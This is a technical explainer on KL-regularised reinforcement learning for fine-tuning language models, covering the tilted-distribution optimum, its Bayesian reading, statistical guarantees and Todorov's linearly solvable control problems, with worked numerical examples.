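# KL-regularised reinforcement learning for fine-tuning pre-trained models: KL-control, Ψ-learning and G-learning

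## Background: policies, rewards and KL divergence

KL-regularised reinforcement learning fine-tunes a model that has already learned from data, most often a language model. Fine-tuning means further training towards a narrower aim, which here is to maximise a numerical reward for the model's outputs minus a penalty for moving its probabilities away from the ones it started with. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The same trade-off appears in stochastic optimal control, the theory of steering systems that move partly at random, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chat assistants on people's judgements of their answers.

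KL-regularised reinforcement learning is meant to address problems with both supervised training and plain reinforcement learning, the two obvious ways to train a text generator. Supervised training on a fixed corpus produces a model that imitates the corpus. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, describes the pre-training of language models as imitation of text scraped from the web, and a good imitation of the web includes its mistakes and its abuse. Reinforcement learning needs no model answers, only a score for whatever the model writes, but the score is usually a stand-in for what the trainer wants. For example, a model trained hard enough on a rule that checks only for rhyme may end up rhyming nonsense. Experiments with Sequence Tutor, a later system for generating music and molecules, include this kind of reward-only training. The training can also overwrite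 grammar, facts and variety of expression, because the reward doesn't measure them. Murphy notes that plain reward maximisation can overfit to the reward function. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, say the KL penalty is meant to keep outputs plausible under the earlier model and avoid degenerate ones.

### A text generator as a policy

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action and receives a reward, and the process moves to a new state whose probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

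A language model already has this form. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and for any text so far it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The state s_t is the prompt x together with the tokens up to that point, and the action a_t is the next token. The next state is the old text with the new token on the end, a rule that *From r to Q* (2024) writes as f(s, a) = s|a, where the bar joins the two. There is no chance in that rule. A robot's designers may have to learn from experience what happens when a wheel turns on gravel, whereas here the programmer knows the transition exactly and all the randomness comes from the policy. (This holds while the model alone is writing. Once a user replies or a search tool returns a page, the next state depends on something outside the model.)

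The episode ends when the model emits a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole completion y of T tokens is the product of the token probabilities:

π(y|x) = π(a_1|s_1) · π(a_2|s_2) · … · π(a_T|s_T)

One can also treat the entire completion as a single action. *CPGD* (2025) describes both the token-level version and this response-level one, in which the prompt is the only state and the episode ends after one step. Such problems are called contextual bandits. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in RLHF, works token by token, while others such as REINFORCE leave-one-out score and update whole completions.

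The choice between treating each token or the whole completion as an action matters most for methods that have to compare actions with each other. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a program can easily compare every possible next token, but it cannot compare all of the about 10^94 possible completions of 20 tokens. The completion-level view fits the reward more naturally, however, because a human judge or an automatic checker normally scores the finished text. In the token-level view, the last token receives this score and every earlier token receives zero.

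### Return, value and the Bellman equation

The quantity that an ordinary reinforcement learner tries to make large is the expected return. From step t the return is

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A discount below 1 keeps the sum finite when an episode may go on for ever, and it gives more weight to early rewards. In text generation the second effect is awkward. Take γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on the last token. Seen from the first token, a 20-token completion is then worth about 0.83 and a 200-token completion about 0.14, so the discount amounts to a strong preference for brevity that nobody may have intended. Completions have finite length, which makes γ = 1 available, and Brown and colleagues use only that value for language models.

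Two functions summarise how good a position is. The value function V_π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards, so V_π(s) is the average of Q_π(s, a) over the policy's own choice of a. For the best possible policy the action values, written Q∗, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

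Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′) ]

The expectation E is over the possible next states s′. In text generation, the only possible next state is the current text with a appended, so the expectation drops out. This leaves a one-step recursion in which the value of a token is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next token.

An agent that knows Q∗ can act optimally by always picking the highest-valued action. As Murphy points out, a finite decision process always has at least one deterministic optimal policy. This is convenient for a robot, but it means that a text generator can attain the maximum reward by giving one fixed completion to each prompt with probability 1, however varied the text it learned from. Adding the KL penalty changes which policy is optimal.

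### Q-learning and policy gradients

Q-learning estimates Q∗ from experience. After observing a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, the algorithm makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the learning rate, and the bracket is the difference between a new estimate (the reward just seen plus the current guess about what follows) and the old one. Because the new estimate depends on another estimate, information about reward travels backwards slowly. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 for reaching the far end and γ = 0.9. After the first episode, the last square has a value of 1 and the others are still at 0. The second episode gives 0.9 to the square before it, and the third gives 0.81 to the first square. Likewise, if the updates run in the order of the text, a score at the end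 of a 200-token completion would need 200 passes over that completion to affect the value of its first token. Brown and colleagues reject one-step targets for RLHF for this reason and use multi-step targets instead.

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy from data generated by another. Its update uses the maximum value over the possible next actions, whichever action the agent that collected the data took next. The data can therefore come from an older version of the model or from logs of a different system. SARSA, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the current policy takes next. SARSA is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy that produces its data, including any random exploration.

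Q-learning provably converges to Q∗ when it uses a table with one entry for every state-action pair, provided that the agent visits every pair infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. No table can hold every possible text, so a neural network has to replace it. The convergence guarantee then no longer holds, and the updates can even diverge.

Policy gradient methods skip the value estimates, or use them only as an aid, and adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. With γ = 1, the gradient of the expected return J is

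∇J = E_π[ Σ_t G_t · ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) ]

The simplest such algorithm, REINFORCE, samples an episode from the current policy and takes a small step along the quantity inside the brackets. Tokens that preceded a high return become more probable. The estimate is noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline b(s_t), often an estimate of the state's value, from G_t. This does not change the estimate's average. For a fixed state, the expected value of b(s)·∇ log π(a|s) is b(s) times the gradient of Σ_a π(a|s), which is zero because the sum is always 1.

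These methods are on-policy in their basic form. The expectation is over the policy's own samples, so after each update the old samples come from slightly the wrong distribution, and reusing them requires reweighting them by the ratio of new to old probabilities. A major practical advantage for language models, as Brown and colleagues explain, is that policy gradient training can start from the pre-trained model, which is already a policy. Q-learning needs initial action values, but a pre-trained model supplies log-probabilities, and starting from random values would discard everything the model learned in pre-training. Much of the theory in the following sections concerns an exact relation between log-probabilities and action values, which removes this obstacle.

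### KL divergence in two directions

For two distributions π and p over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(π||p) = Σ_a π(a) · log[ π(a) / p(a) ]

The KL divergence KL(π‖p) is the average, over outcomes drawn from π, of the logarithm of each outcome's probability under π divided by its probability under p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is infinite if π gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. Some papers, including *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026), use base-2 logarithms and so measure it in bits, where one bit is about 0.693 nats.

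The order of the arguments matters. Suppose that a reference policy p gives each of two tokens probability 0.5, and that fine-tuning has produced a policy π with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Then

KL(π||p) = 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

KL(p||π) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

The first is the reverse KL, averaged over the policy's samples, and the second is the forward KL, averaged over the reference's. The gap between them widens as π assigns less probability to the second token. At probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the reverse KL is 0.685 nats and the forward KL is 2.76. When the second token's probability reaches zero, the reverse KL is only ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. The usual RLHF penalty uses the reverse KL, so it stays bounded here even though the policy never produces a token that makes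 up half of the reference's output.

Pre-training uses the forward direction, with the data in place of the reference. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the data, and *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) writes this loss as KL(data||model) plus the entropy of the data. The entropy does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss also minimises the forward KL. The loss therefore heavily penalises assigning a tiny probability to anything that occurs in the corpus with some frequency, and this applies equally to the corpus's faults and merits.

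### The chain rule: from tokens to whole sequences

The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole completions is a sum over every possible string. There are infinitely many strings, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, do not expect an efficient exact algorithm for neural models. The chain rule breaks this divergence into KL divergences between next-token distributions, each of which is a finite sum over the vocabulary.

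The proof is short. Both π(y|x) and p(y|x) are products of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

log[ π(y|x) / p(y|x) ] = Σ_t log[ π(a_t|s_t) / p(a_t|s_t) ]

Now average both sides over completions drawn from π. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over completions, by definition. On the right, take the term for step t and hold the state s_t fixed. The token a_t then has distribution π(·|s_t), and the average of the term is exactly the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions in that state. Averaging over the states that π reaches, and adding up the steps, gives

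KL( π(·|x) || p(·|x) ) = E_π[ Σ_t KL( π(·|s_t) || p(·|s_t) ) ]

The identity also holds for completions of different lengths if the end-of-text token counts as an ordinary token and every later step contributes zero. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states it in this form, for sequences of random length.

Every term in the sum has weight 1. A discount factor below 1 breaks the equality, which is why Brown and colleagues call the token-level and completion-level views equivalent only at γ = 1. Suppose a fine-tuned model diverges from its reference by 0.01 nats at each of 200 tokens. The divergence between the two distributions over completions is then 2 nats. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is only about 0.87 nats. Most of the shortfall comes from the later tokens, where the policy could move away from the reference with little penalty.

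The average on the right also covers only states that π reaches. A partial text that the fine-tuned model never produces adds nothing to the sum, however differently the two models would continue it. Similarly, the penalty in training is averaged over the prompts in use, so it does not directly penalise changes in the model's behaviour on other prompts.

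## The KL-regularised objective and its exact solution

Fix one prompt and treat each whole completion y as a single action with reward r(y). Let p be the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The KL-regularised objective for a policy π is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π||p)

With a penalty coefficient β > 0, each additional nat of KL divergence from p lowers J by β, so moving further from p is worthwhile only if it raises expected reward by at least β per nat. Much of the theoretical literature instead uses the inverse temperature, η = 1/β. A few lines of algebra give the exact maximiser of J over all policies and the exact amount by which any other policy falls short.

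### Deriving the optimum

Written out as sums, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ_y π(y)·log[ π(y) / p(y) ]

Since r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β·Σ_y π(y)·log[ π(y) / ( p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

This would be −β times a KL divergence if p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) summed to 1 over all completions. In general it doesn't, so call its sum Z and divide by it:

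Z = Σ_y p(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now replace the denominator inside the logarithm with Z·π*(y). The term log Z comes out of the sum as a constant, because the probabilities π(y) add up to 1, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π||π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π*. So the tilted distribution π* is the unique optimum, with value β·log Z. The proof needs Z to be finite, which it is whenever the rewards have an upper bound.

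Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, gave this proof for language models and remarked that an influential 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues had stated the optimum without deriving it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces the result to the earlier literature on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem of probabilistic inference. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reaches the same formula by calculus. Setting the derivative of J to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1, gives log[π(y)/p(y)] = r(y)/β + constant. J is strictly concave in π, so the maximum is unique.

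Taking the ratio of two completions removes Z:

log[ π*(y) / π*(y′) ] = log[ p(y) / p(y′) ] + ( r(y) − r(y′) ) / β

A reward advantage of β therefore multiplies the odds of one completion against another by e. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, and doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β. The odds formula gives β a meaning relative to the scale of the reward, although Korbak and colleagues describe it as a hyperparameter without a clear meaning. Readers can therefore infer little from a published value such as β = 0.1 about how far a model may move unless the reward's scale is also reported. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, rearranges the same formula to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities.

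### A three-outcome example

Suppose a model has only three possible completions, A, B and C, with reference probabilities (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and rewards (0, 1, 3). C has the highest reward, but the model rarely writes it. At β = 1, the weights p·exp(r) are 0.700, 0.680 and 1.004. Their sum, Z, is 2.384, and dividing each weight by Z gives the probabilities in the middle row of this table.

| β | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) | Expected reward | KL(π*‖p), nats | J(π*) |
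|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (the reference) | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.294 | 0.115 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 | 1.55 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.888 | 2.74 | 2.37 | 1.56 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The identity also gives the score of any other policy. At β = 1, a policy that always writes C gets the full reward of 3 but has a KL penalty of log(1/0.05), about 2.996 nats, so it scores 0.004. The reference policy scores 0.40, so at this β, maximising reward alone is worse than not training.

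B's probability first rises and then falls as β shrinks. *BRAT* (2026), a paper on repeated post-training of language models, shows that as 1/β grows, the probability of a completion y changes at the rate π*(y)·(r(y) − m), where m is the current expected reward. So B's probability rises while its reward of 1 is above m, and falls once C has raised m above 1.

As β grows without limit, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every completion and π* approaches p. As β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the completions with the highest reward. If several tie, they keep their relative probabilities under p, whereas plain reward maximisation allows any split of the probability among them. The KL divergence stays finite in this limit, approaching −log of the total reference probability of the best completions, which for C is log 20, or 3.00 nats.

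A completion with p(y) = 0 has π*(y) = 0 at every β, however high its reward. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, note that a policy giving such an outcome any probability has an objective of minus infinity. Neural language models normally give every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. For a completion with a reference probability of one in a billion to become as likely under π* as one with a reference probability near 1, its reward must be higher by β·log(10^9), about 21β. A trainer who samples completions would probably never see it, and so never learn its reward.

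### A penalty, a budget and the frontier between them

A trainer could instead maximise expected reward subject to a fixed limit on the divergence, KL(π||p) ≤ K. The solutions are the same family of tilted distributions. If π* is the optimum for some β and K is its divergence from p, then any policy within that limit that had a higher expected reward would also have a higher J, which contradicts the optimality of π*. In the example, a limit of 0.68 nats and a penalty coefficient of 1 give the same policy.

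Going from a budget back to a coefficient requires knowing how the divergence depends on β. Write λ for 1/β and differentiate log Z:

d(log Z)/dλ = Σ_y p(y)·r(y)·exp(λ·r(y)) / Z = E_π*[r]

Differentiating again gives the variance of the reward under π*, so

d E_π*[r] / dλ = Var_π*(r)

The divergence is KL(π*||p) = λ·E_π*[r] − log Z, and its derivative with respect to λ is λ·Var_π*(r). *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) and *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) both use this derivative to show that the divergence never falls as the penalty weakens. If p can produce completions with different rewards, the divergence strictly rises, so each budget between zero and the maximum (3.00 nats in the example) corresponds to exactly one β.

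The penalty and the budget still behave differently when there are many prompts. With one β for all of them, the policy moves furthest on prompts where the reward varies most between likely completions, and hardly moves where those completions score alike. A separate budget of K nats for each prompt allows the same movement on every prompt, which implies a different β for each. Rescaling the reward changes the solution under a fixed penalty but not under a fixed budget.

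Plotting expected reward against KL divergence from p for every β traces the reward-KL frontier, which gives the highest expected reward possible at each divergence. Dividing the derivative of expected reward by that of divergence shows that the frontier's slope at the point for a given β is β. In the example, increasing the divergence by 0.01 nats raises expected reward by about 0.01 at β = 1 and about 0.005 at β = 0.5. Further increases in divergence always add less and less reward.

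The start of the frontier has a simple shape. For small λ, the gain in reward is about λ·Var_p(r) and the divergence about ½·λ²·Var_p(r). Eliminating λ gives

gain ≈ √( 2·Var_p(r)·KL(π*||p) )

So reward initially rises with the square root of the divergence, and faster when the reference's samples vary more in quality. If every sample for a prompt fails, the variance is zero and the penalised optimum on those samples is the reference itself. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) shows that, for a bounded reward, the expected rewards of two policies differ by at most a constant times the square root of their KL divergence, however large that divergence is. For rewards spanning 3 units, the standard constant gives a bound of 3·√(KL/2), which is 1.75 at 0.68 nats, compared with an actual gain of 1.15 in the example.

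### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, a prior multiplied by a factor and renormalised. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat π* as a Bayesian posterior.

1. A language model is a probability distribution over texts, and its users want it to remain one. Plain reward maximisation collapses it onto the best text, even with perfect exploration and a reward that captures human preferences perfectly.
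2. The pre-trained model p is a prior: it describes which texts to expect before anyone takes the reward into account.
3. Let O be a yes-or-no variable, with O = 1 meaning that a text meets the standard expressed by the reward. Set the probability of O = 1 given the text y to exp(r(y)). This requires r(y) ≤ 0, since a probability cannot exceed 1. If r(y) is the log-probability that y is inoffensive, for instance, then exp(r(y)) is the probability that it is inoffensive.
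4. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of texts given O = 1 is p(y)·exp(r(y))/Z, where Z is the prior probability of O = 1. This is the tilted distribution at β = 1. Any other β amounts to rescaling the reward.
5. No network may be able to represent this posterior exactly, so the trainer looks for the closest one. Variational inference does this by maximising a lower bound on log P(O = 1), and Jensen's inequality gives the bound E_π[r] − KL(π||p). That is J at β = 1, and it falls short of log Z by exactly KL(π||π*).

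The argument is mathematically sound. Requiring negative rewards does not restrict it when rewards are bounded, because subtracting a constant leaves π* unchanged. Subtracting 3 from each reward in the example gives likelihoods of 0.050, 0.135 and 1 at β = 1, and P(O = 1) is 0.119.

Rejection sampling can also carry out this inference. It draws a text y from p, accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward, and otherwise discards it and draws again. The accepted texts follow π* exactly. In the example, about 12% of draws are accepted at β = 1 and about 6% at β = 0.5. Korbak and colleagues regard this kind of filtering as the sampling counterpart of KL-regularised training, since both approximate the same target, and a developer can choose the target separately from the method for reaching it. This separation seems the most useful part of their account,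 because when a fine-tuned model behaves badly, either the target was wrong or the training missed it, and the two problems need different remedies.

In the filtering scheme, O is a coin toss whose odds the developer sets, so it need not represent anything that someone observed. Subtracting 10 instead of 3 from every reward gives the same posterior but a far smaller P(O = 1), so the reward does not determine how probable the supposed evidence is. The reward does not determine β either, and halving β squares every likelihood, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. The Bayesian reading is literal when β = 1 and the reward is the log-probability that the text has some property. It is not literal when the reward is a score fitted to people's comparisons of two answers. Differences in that score determine the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other, but exp(r) for a single answer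 is not the probability of any judgement that a person made. Fan more carefully calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and π* a Gibbs posterior, the name statisticians use for updates of this form that have no literal likelihood.

Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a KL divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. They infer that divergence minimisation must explain why the KL-regularised method succeeds. But J(π) and −β·KL(π||π*) differ only by a constant, so no observation could favour one description of this objective over the other. The comparison with Generative Distributional Control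 is better evidence that the choice of target matters more than the choice of algorithm.

### What a trained network reaches

The results above concern the maximiser over all possible distributions, but a trainer adjusts the parameters of one network for a limited number of steps, using a limited number of samples. By the identity, the resulting policy π falls short of the maximum by β·KL(π||π*), which need not be small. Fan states that the equivalence holds for the target and does not claim that practical RLHF algorithms reach it, since many of them optimise surrogates for J.

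The direction of the divergence matters when training stops short of the target, because J penalises the reverse KL from π*. At β = 1 in the example, a policy that never writes B and otherwise keeps the proportions of π* loses only 0.34, and with a score of 0.53 it still beats the reference, although π* would write B more than a quarter of the time. A near-optimal J is compatible with missing parts of the target. (Actual losses of variety in trained models have further causes.)

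One alternative is to minimise the forward divergence KL(π*||π), which Fan shows amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the reference's samples, each weighted by exp(r/β). The identity shows that maximising J minimises the reverse divergence, although Fan presents penalised reinforcement learning as a forward projection too. The two methods therefore share an optimum only if the network can represent π*. The effective sample size of the weighted samples also shrinks as β falls. By the usual measure, 100 samples from the reference in the example are equivalent to about 90 samples from π* at β = 3, 25 at β = 1 and 6 at β = 0.5.

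Some evidence suggests that training runs do not depend much on the exact form of the objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reached a threshold. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward during RLHF grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a result that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained. The frontier has this shape near the reference, which may be part of the explanation. However, the frontier describes the optimal policies for different values of β, and the policies that a run passes through on its way to one optimum need not lie on it.

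### What strong concavity buys statistically

In practice the trainer must also estimate the reward. Let r̂ be an estimate with error Δ(y) = r̂(y) − r(y), and suppose the trainer computes the tilted distribution for r̂ exactly. Without a KL penalty, a small error can reverse the order of two completions, and the loss is then of the same size as the error. With the penalty, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that the loss in J is at most (1/β)·E[Δ²], where the expectation is over a policy tilted by a mixture of r and r̂. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) derives a similar bound directly from the gap identity. The loss is second-order because J is flat to first order at its maximum. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 lowers J by at most about 0.001.

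This changes how much data a learner needs. Estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√n after n samples, so its square shrinks as 1/n. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimum is therefore proportional to 1/(βε), compared with 1/ε² in the usual analysis. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these values are 1,000 and 10,000, before constants and a logarithmic term for the richness of the set of candidate reward functions. Zhao and colleagues analyse a two-stage algorithm that fits a reward to rated samples from the reference policy, then samples from the resulting tilted policy and refits on all the data. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, proportional to the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε², so the advantage disappears when ε is larger than β.

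The result depends on coverage, meaning that accuracy on samples from the reference must imply accuracy elsewhere. The number of samples needed in the first stage grows with D²/β², where D measures how badly coverage fails. When the feedback is comparisons instead of ratings, the guarantee also includes a factor exponential in the largest possible reward.

Other work measures regret, the total shortfall in J over T rounds of learning. For a bandit with K possible actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Ji and colleagues prove that regret grows as (K/β)·log²T when β is above √(K/T), and that no algorithm can improve on (K/β)·log T. Below that threshold, regret grows as √(KT), as it does without a penalty. With 10 actions and 100,000 rounds, the threshold is β = 0.01. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions before tilting. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) show in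 *When Greedy Sampling Explores* that the bonus is unnecessary if the penalty is strong, because the tilted policy gives every action at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability and so keeps trying every action the reference policy might take. Their bound contains a factor of exp(2/β), which is about 7 at β = 1 and about 500 million at β = 0.1.

These fast rates describe how quickly the learner approaches π*, which is easier when the penalty is strong. As β grows, the learner can score almost perfectly on the regularised objective by copying the reference and learning nothing. Ji and colleagues therefore warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may not do well on reward alone, and they note that the sample requirement remains 1/ε² in theoretical work that measures plain reward. The analyses also assume that the learner can sample from the tilted distribution for any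 estimated reward. Zhao and colleagues assign this step to an oracle, and language-model training can only approximate it.

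## KL-control: stochastic optimal control with divergence as the cost

The tilted distribution gives the probability of a whole completion. But a language model generates one token at a time, and the right probability for a token depends on everything that might follow it. Researchers in stochastic optimal control solved this sequential problem in the 2000s, with robots and other physical systems in mind.

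### Choosing where the system goes next

Stochastic optimal control seeks to minimise the expected total cost of running a system. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the subject overlaps heavily with reinforcement learning. *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2012) treats reinforcement learning as the case in which the controller does not know the dynamics or the costs and must learn from samples.

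*Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) describes the classical method as computing a value for every state from a Bellman equation, then deriving the best action from those values. This is often impractical because, in a general problem, finding the best action in a state means trying every action. The number of states is also often too large for the method to work at all, according to *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009).

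In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov found a class of problems that can be solved without searching over actions. The system has passive dynamics p(s′|s), which are the probabilities of its next state without control. The controller replaces these with its own distribution π(s′|s) instead of picking from a list of actions. It may choose any distribution that gives zero probability to every transition that has zero probability under p. The cost of each step is the designer's chosen cost for the current state plus the divergence KL(π||p).

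Todorov explains the divergence as a price. Before each transition, the controller agrees to pay log[π(s′|s)/p(s′|s)] if the next state is s′. The price is positive for transitions the controller has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The average price is the KL divergence. For a language model, the passive dynamics are the reference policy, and the price of a token is the log-ratio in the KL penalty.

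### The soft Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the highest achievable value, from state s onwards, of expected reward minus β times the divergence. If s′ is the state that follows from action a, then

V(s) = max over π of Σ_a π(a|s)·[ r(s, a) + V(s′) − β·log( π(a|s) / p(a|s) ) ]

This is the single-step objective again, with r(s, a) + V(s′) in place of the reward. The same algebra therefore solves it:

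V(s) = β·log Σ_a p(a|s)·exp( (r(s, a) + V(s′)) / β )

π*(a|s) = p(a|s)·exp( (r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)) / β )

The equation for V is the soft Bellman equation. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over next actions, whereas this equation takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials. The result lies between the reference policy's average of r + V and the highest value of r + V among the actions the reference might take. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks to zero.

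Now define z(s) = exp(V(s)/β), which Todorov calls the desirability of a state. Dividing the soft Bellman equation by β and exponentiating both sides gives

z(s) = Σ_a p(a|s)·exp(r(s, a)/β)·z(s′)

π*(a|s) = p(a|s)·exp(r(s, a)/β)·z(s′) / z(s)

The equation for z contains no maximum and no logarithm. It is linear: each z is a weighted sum of other z's, and the weights depend only on the reference policy and the rewards. Substituting the equation into itself until the episode ends gives

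z(s) = E_p[ exp(R/β) | s ]

where R is the total reward still to come. So the value of behaving optimally is a property of the reference policy's own behaviour, and one can estimate it from the reference's samples without knowing the optimal policy. Kappen and colleagues call the result surprising.

In problems where the system can return to earlier states, the linear equation makes z an eigenvector of a known matrix. Todorov computes it by setting every z to 1 and applying the equation repeatedly, which always converges. In his simulations on randomly generated problems, the number of repetitions needed did not grow systematically with the number of states. The supplement to *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) compares the method with policy iteration, a standard alternative, on a simulated car that has to park at a set point on a hill. Todorov's method was more than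 ten times faster. He also gave a version that learns z from observed transitions, and it converged faster than Q-learning in the larger of two mazes.

A discount factor γ below 1 makes the equation nonlinear in z, because z(s′) then appears as z(s′)^γ. This is another reason to use γ = 1 for text.

### A two-token tree

Consider a model that writes two tokens, each either A or B. Under the reference policy, the first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the second is A or B with probability 0.5 each. The text "BA" has a reward of 2, and the other three texts have a reward of 0. Let β = 1.

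The calculation runs backwards from the end. Finished texts have z = 1, since no reward remains. After a first token of A nothing can earn a reward, so z(A) = 1. After a first token of B,

z(B) = 0.5·e² + 0.5·1 ≈ 4.19

and at the start

z(root) = 0.9·1 + 0.1·4.19 ≈ 1.32

The optimal probability of starting with B is 0.1·4.19/1.32, or 0.318, about three times the reference's. After B, the optimal probability of A is 0.5·e²/4.19, or 0.881. Multiplying the two gives 0.280 for "BA". The formula for whole completions gives the same answer, 0.05·e²/1.32, because z(B), the 4.19 in both fractions, cancels.

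| Text | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | log(π*/p) | Reward minus log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.450 | 0 | 0.341 | −0.277 | 0.277 |
| AB | 0.450 | 0 | 0.341 | −0.277 | 0.277 |
| BA | 0.050 | 2 | 0.280 | 1.723 | 0.277 |
| BB | 0.050 | 0 | 0.038 | −0.277 | 0.277 |

Every entry in the last column equals V(root), the logarithm of 1.32. Under the optimal policy, the reward of each text exceeds its KL penalty by the same amount. If the difference were larger for one text than for another, the controller could do better by shifting some probability towards the text with the larger difference.

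The reward arrives only after the second token, but it also changes the probability of the first. The size of that change depends on using the soft value. From B, the reference policy earns 1 on average, since it completes "BA" half the time. A controller that tilted the first token by this average would start with B only 23% of the time. The soft value of B is higher, at log 4.19, or 1.43, because the optimal policy completes "BA" much more often than the reference does, and the extra reward exceeds the KL penalty.

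In text generation, every token makes the text longer, so the system never returns to an earlier state and a single backward pass is enough to compute z. But that pass would have to visit every possible continuation, which is infeasible with a real vocabulary. Sampling from the reference can estimate z instead, but it works poorly when rewarded texts are rare. In the example, a batch of 20 reference samples contains no "BA" about 36% of the time. The estimate of z(root) is then exactly 1, the value it would have if there were no reward.

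### Control that no policy can carry out

Todorov's controller can give the next state almost any distribution, but few machines allow this. In *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Fox (2016) describes the usual situation, in which each action has a fixed distribution over next states and the policy can only choose how to mix these distributions. Suppose that a robot's attempts to move to the next square succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave it where it is. No policy can then achieve a KL solution in which the robot moves with probability 0.95.

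Todorov proposed a way round this limit for problems with a finite list of actions. He builds a linearly solvable problem in which the controller can still choose each original action, with the same transition probabilities and cost. In a grid world with obstacles and random costs, the optimal values of the two problems had a squared correlation of 0.986. Costs were lower in the new problem, as expected, because its controller can do more than the original one. Todorov says that theoretical results about the quality of this approximation are hard to derive.

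In their 2010 report *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar object that the construction replaces a tabular problem with a continuous one and does not help when states and actions are already continuous. For the continuous case, Kappen and colleagues had proposed using the KL solution directly when the noise is Gaussian and the control cost is quadratic. Rawlik and colleagues give a one-step, one-dimensional counterexample to this proposal.

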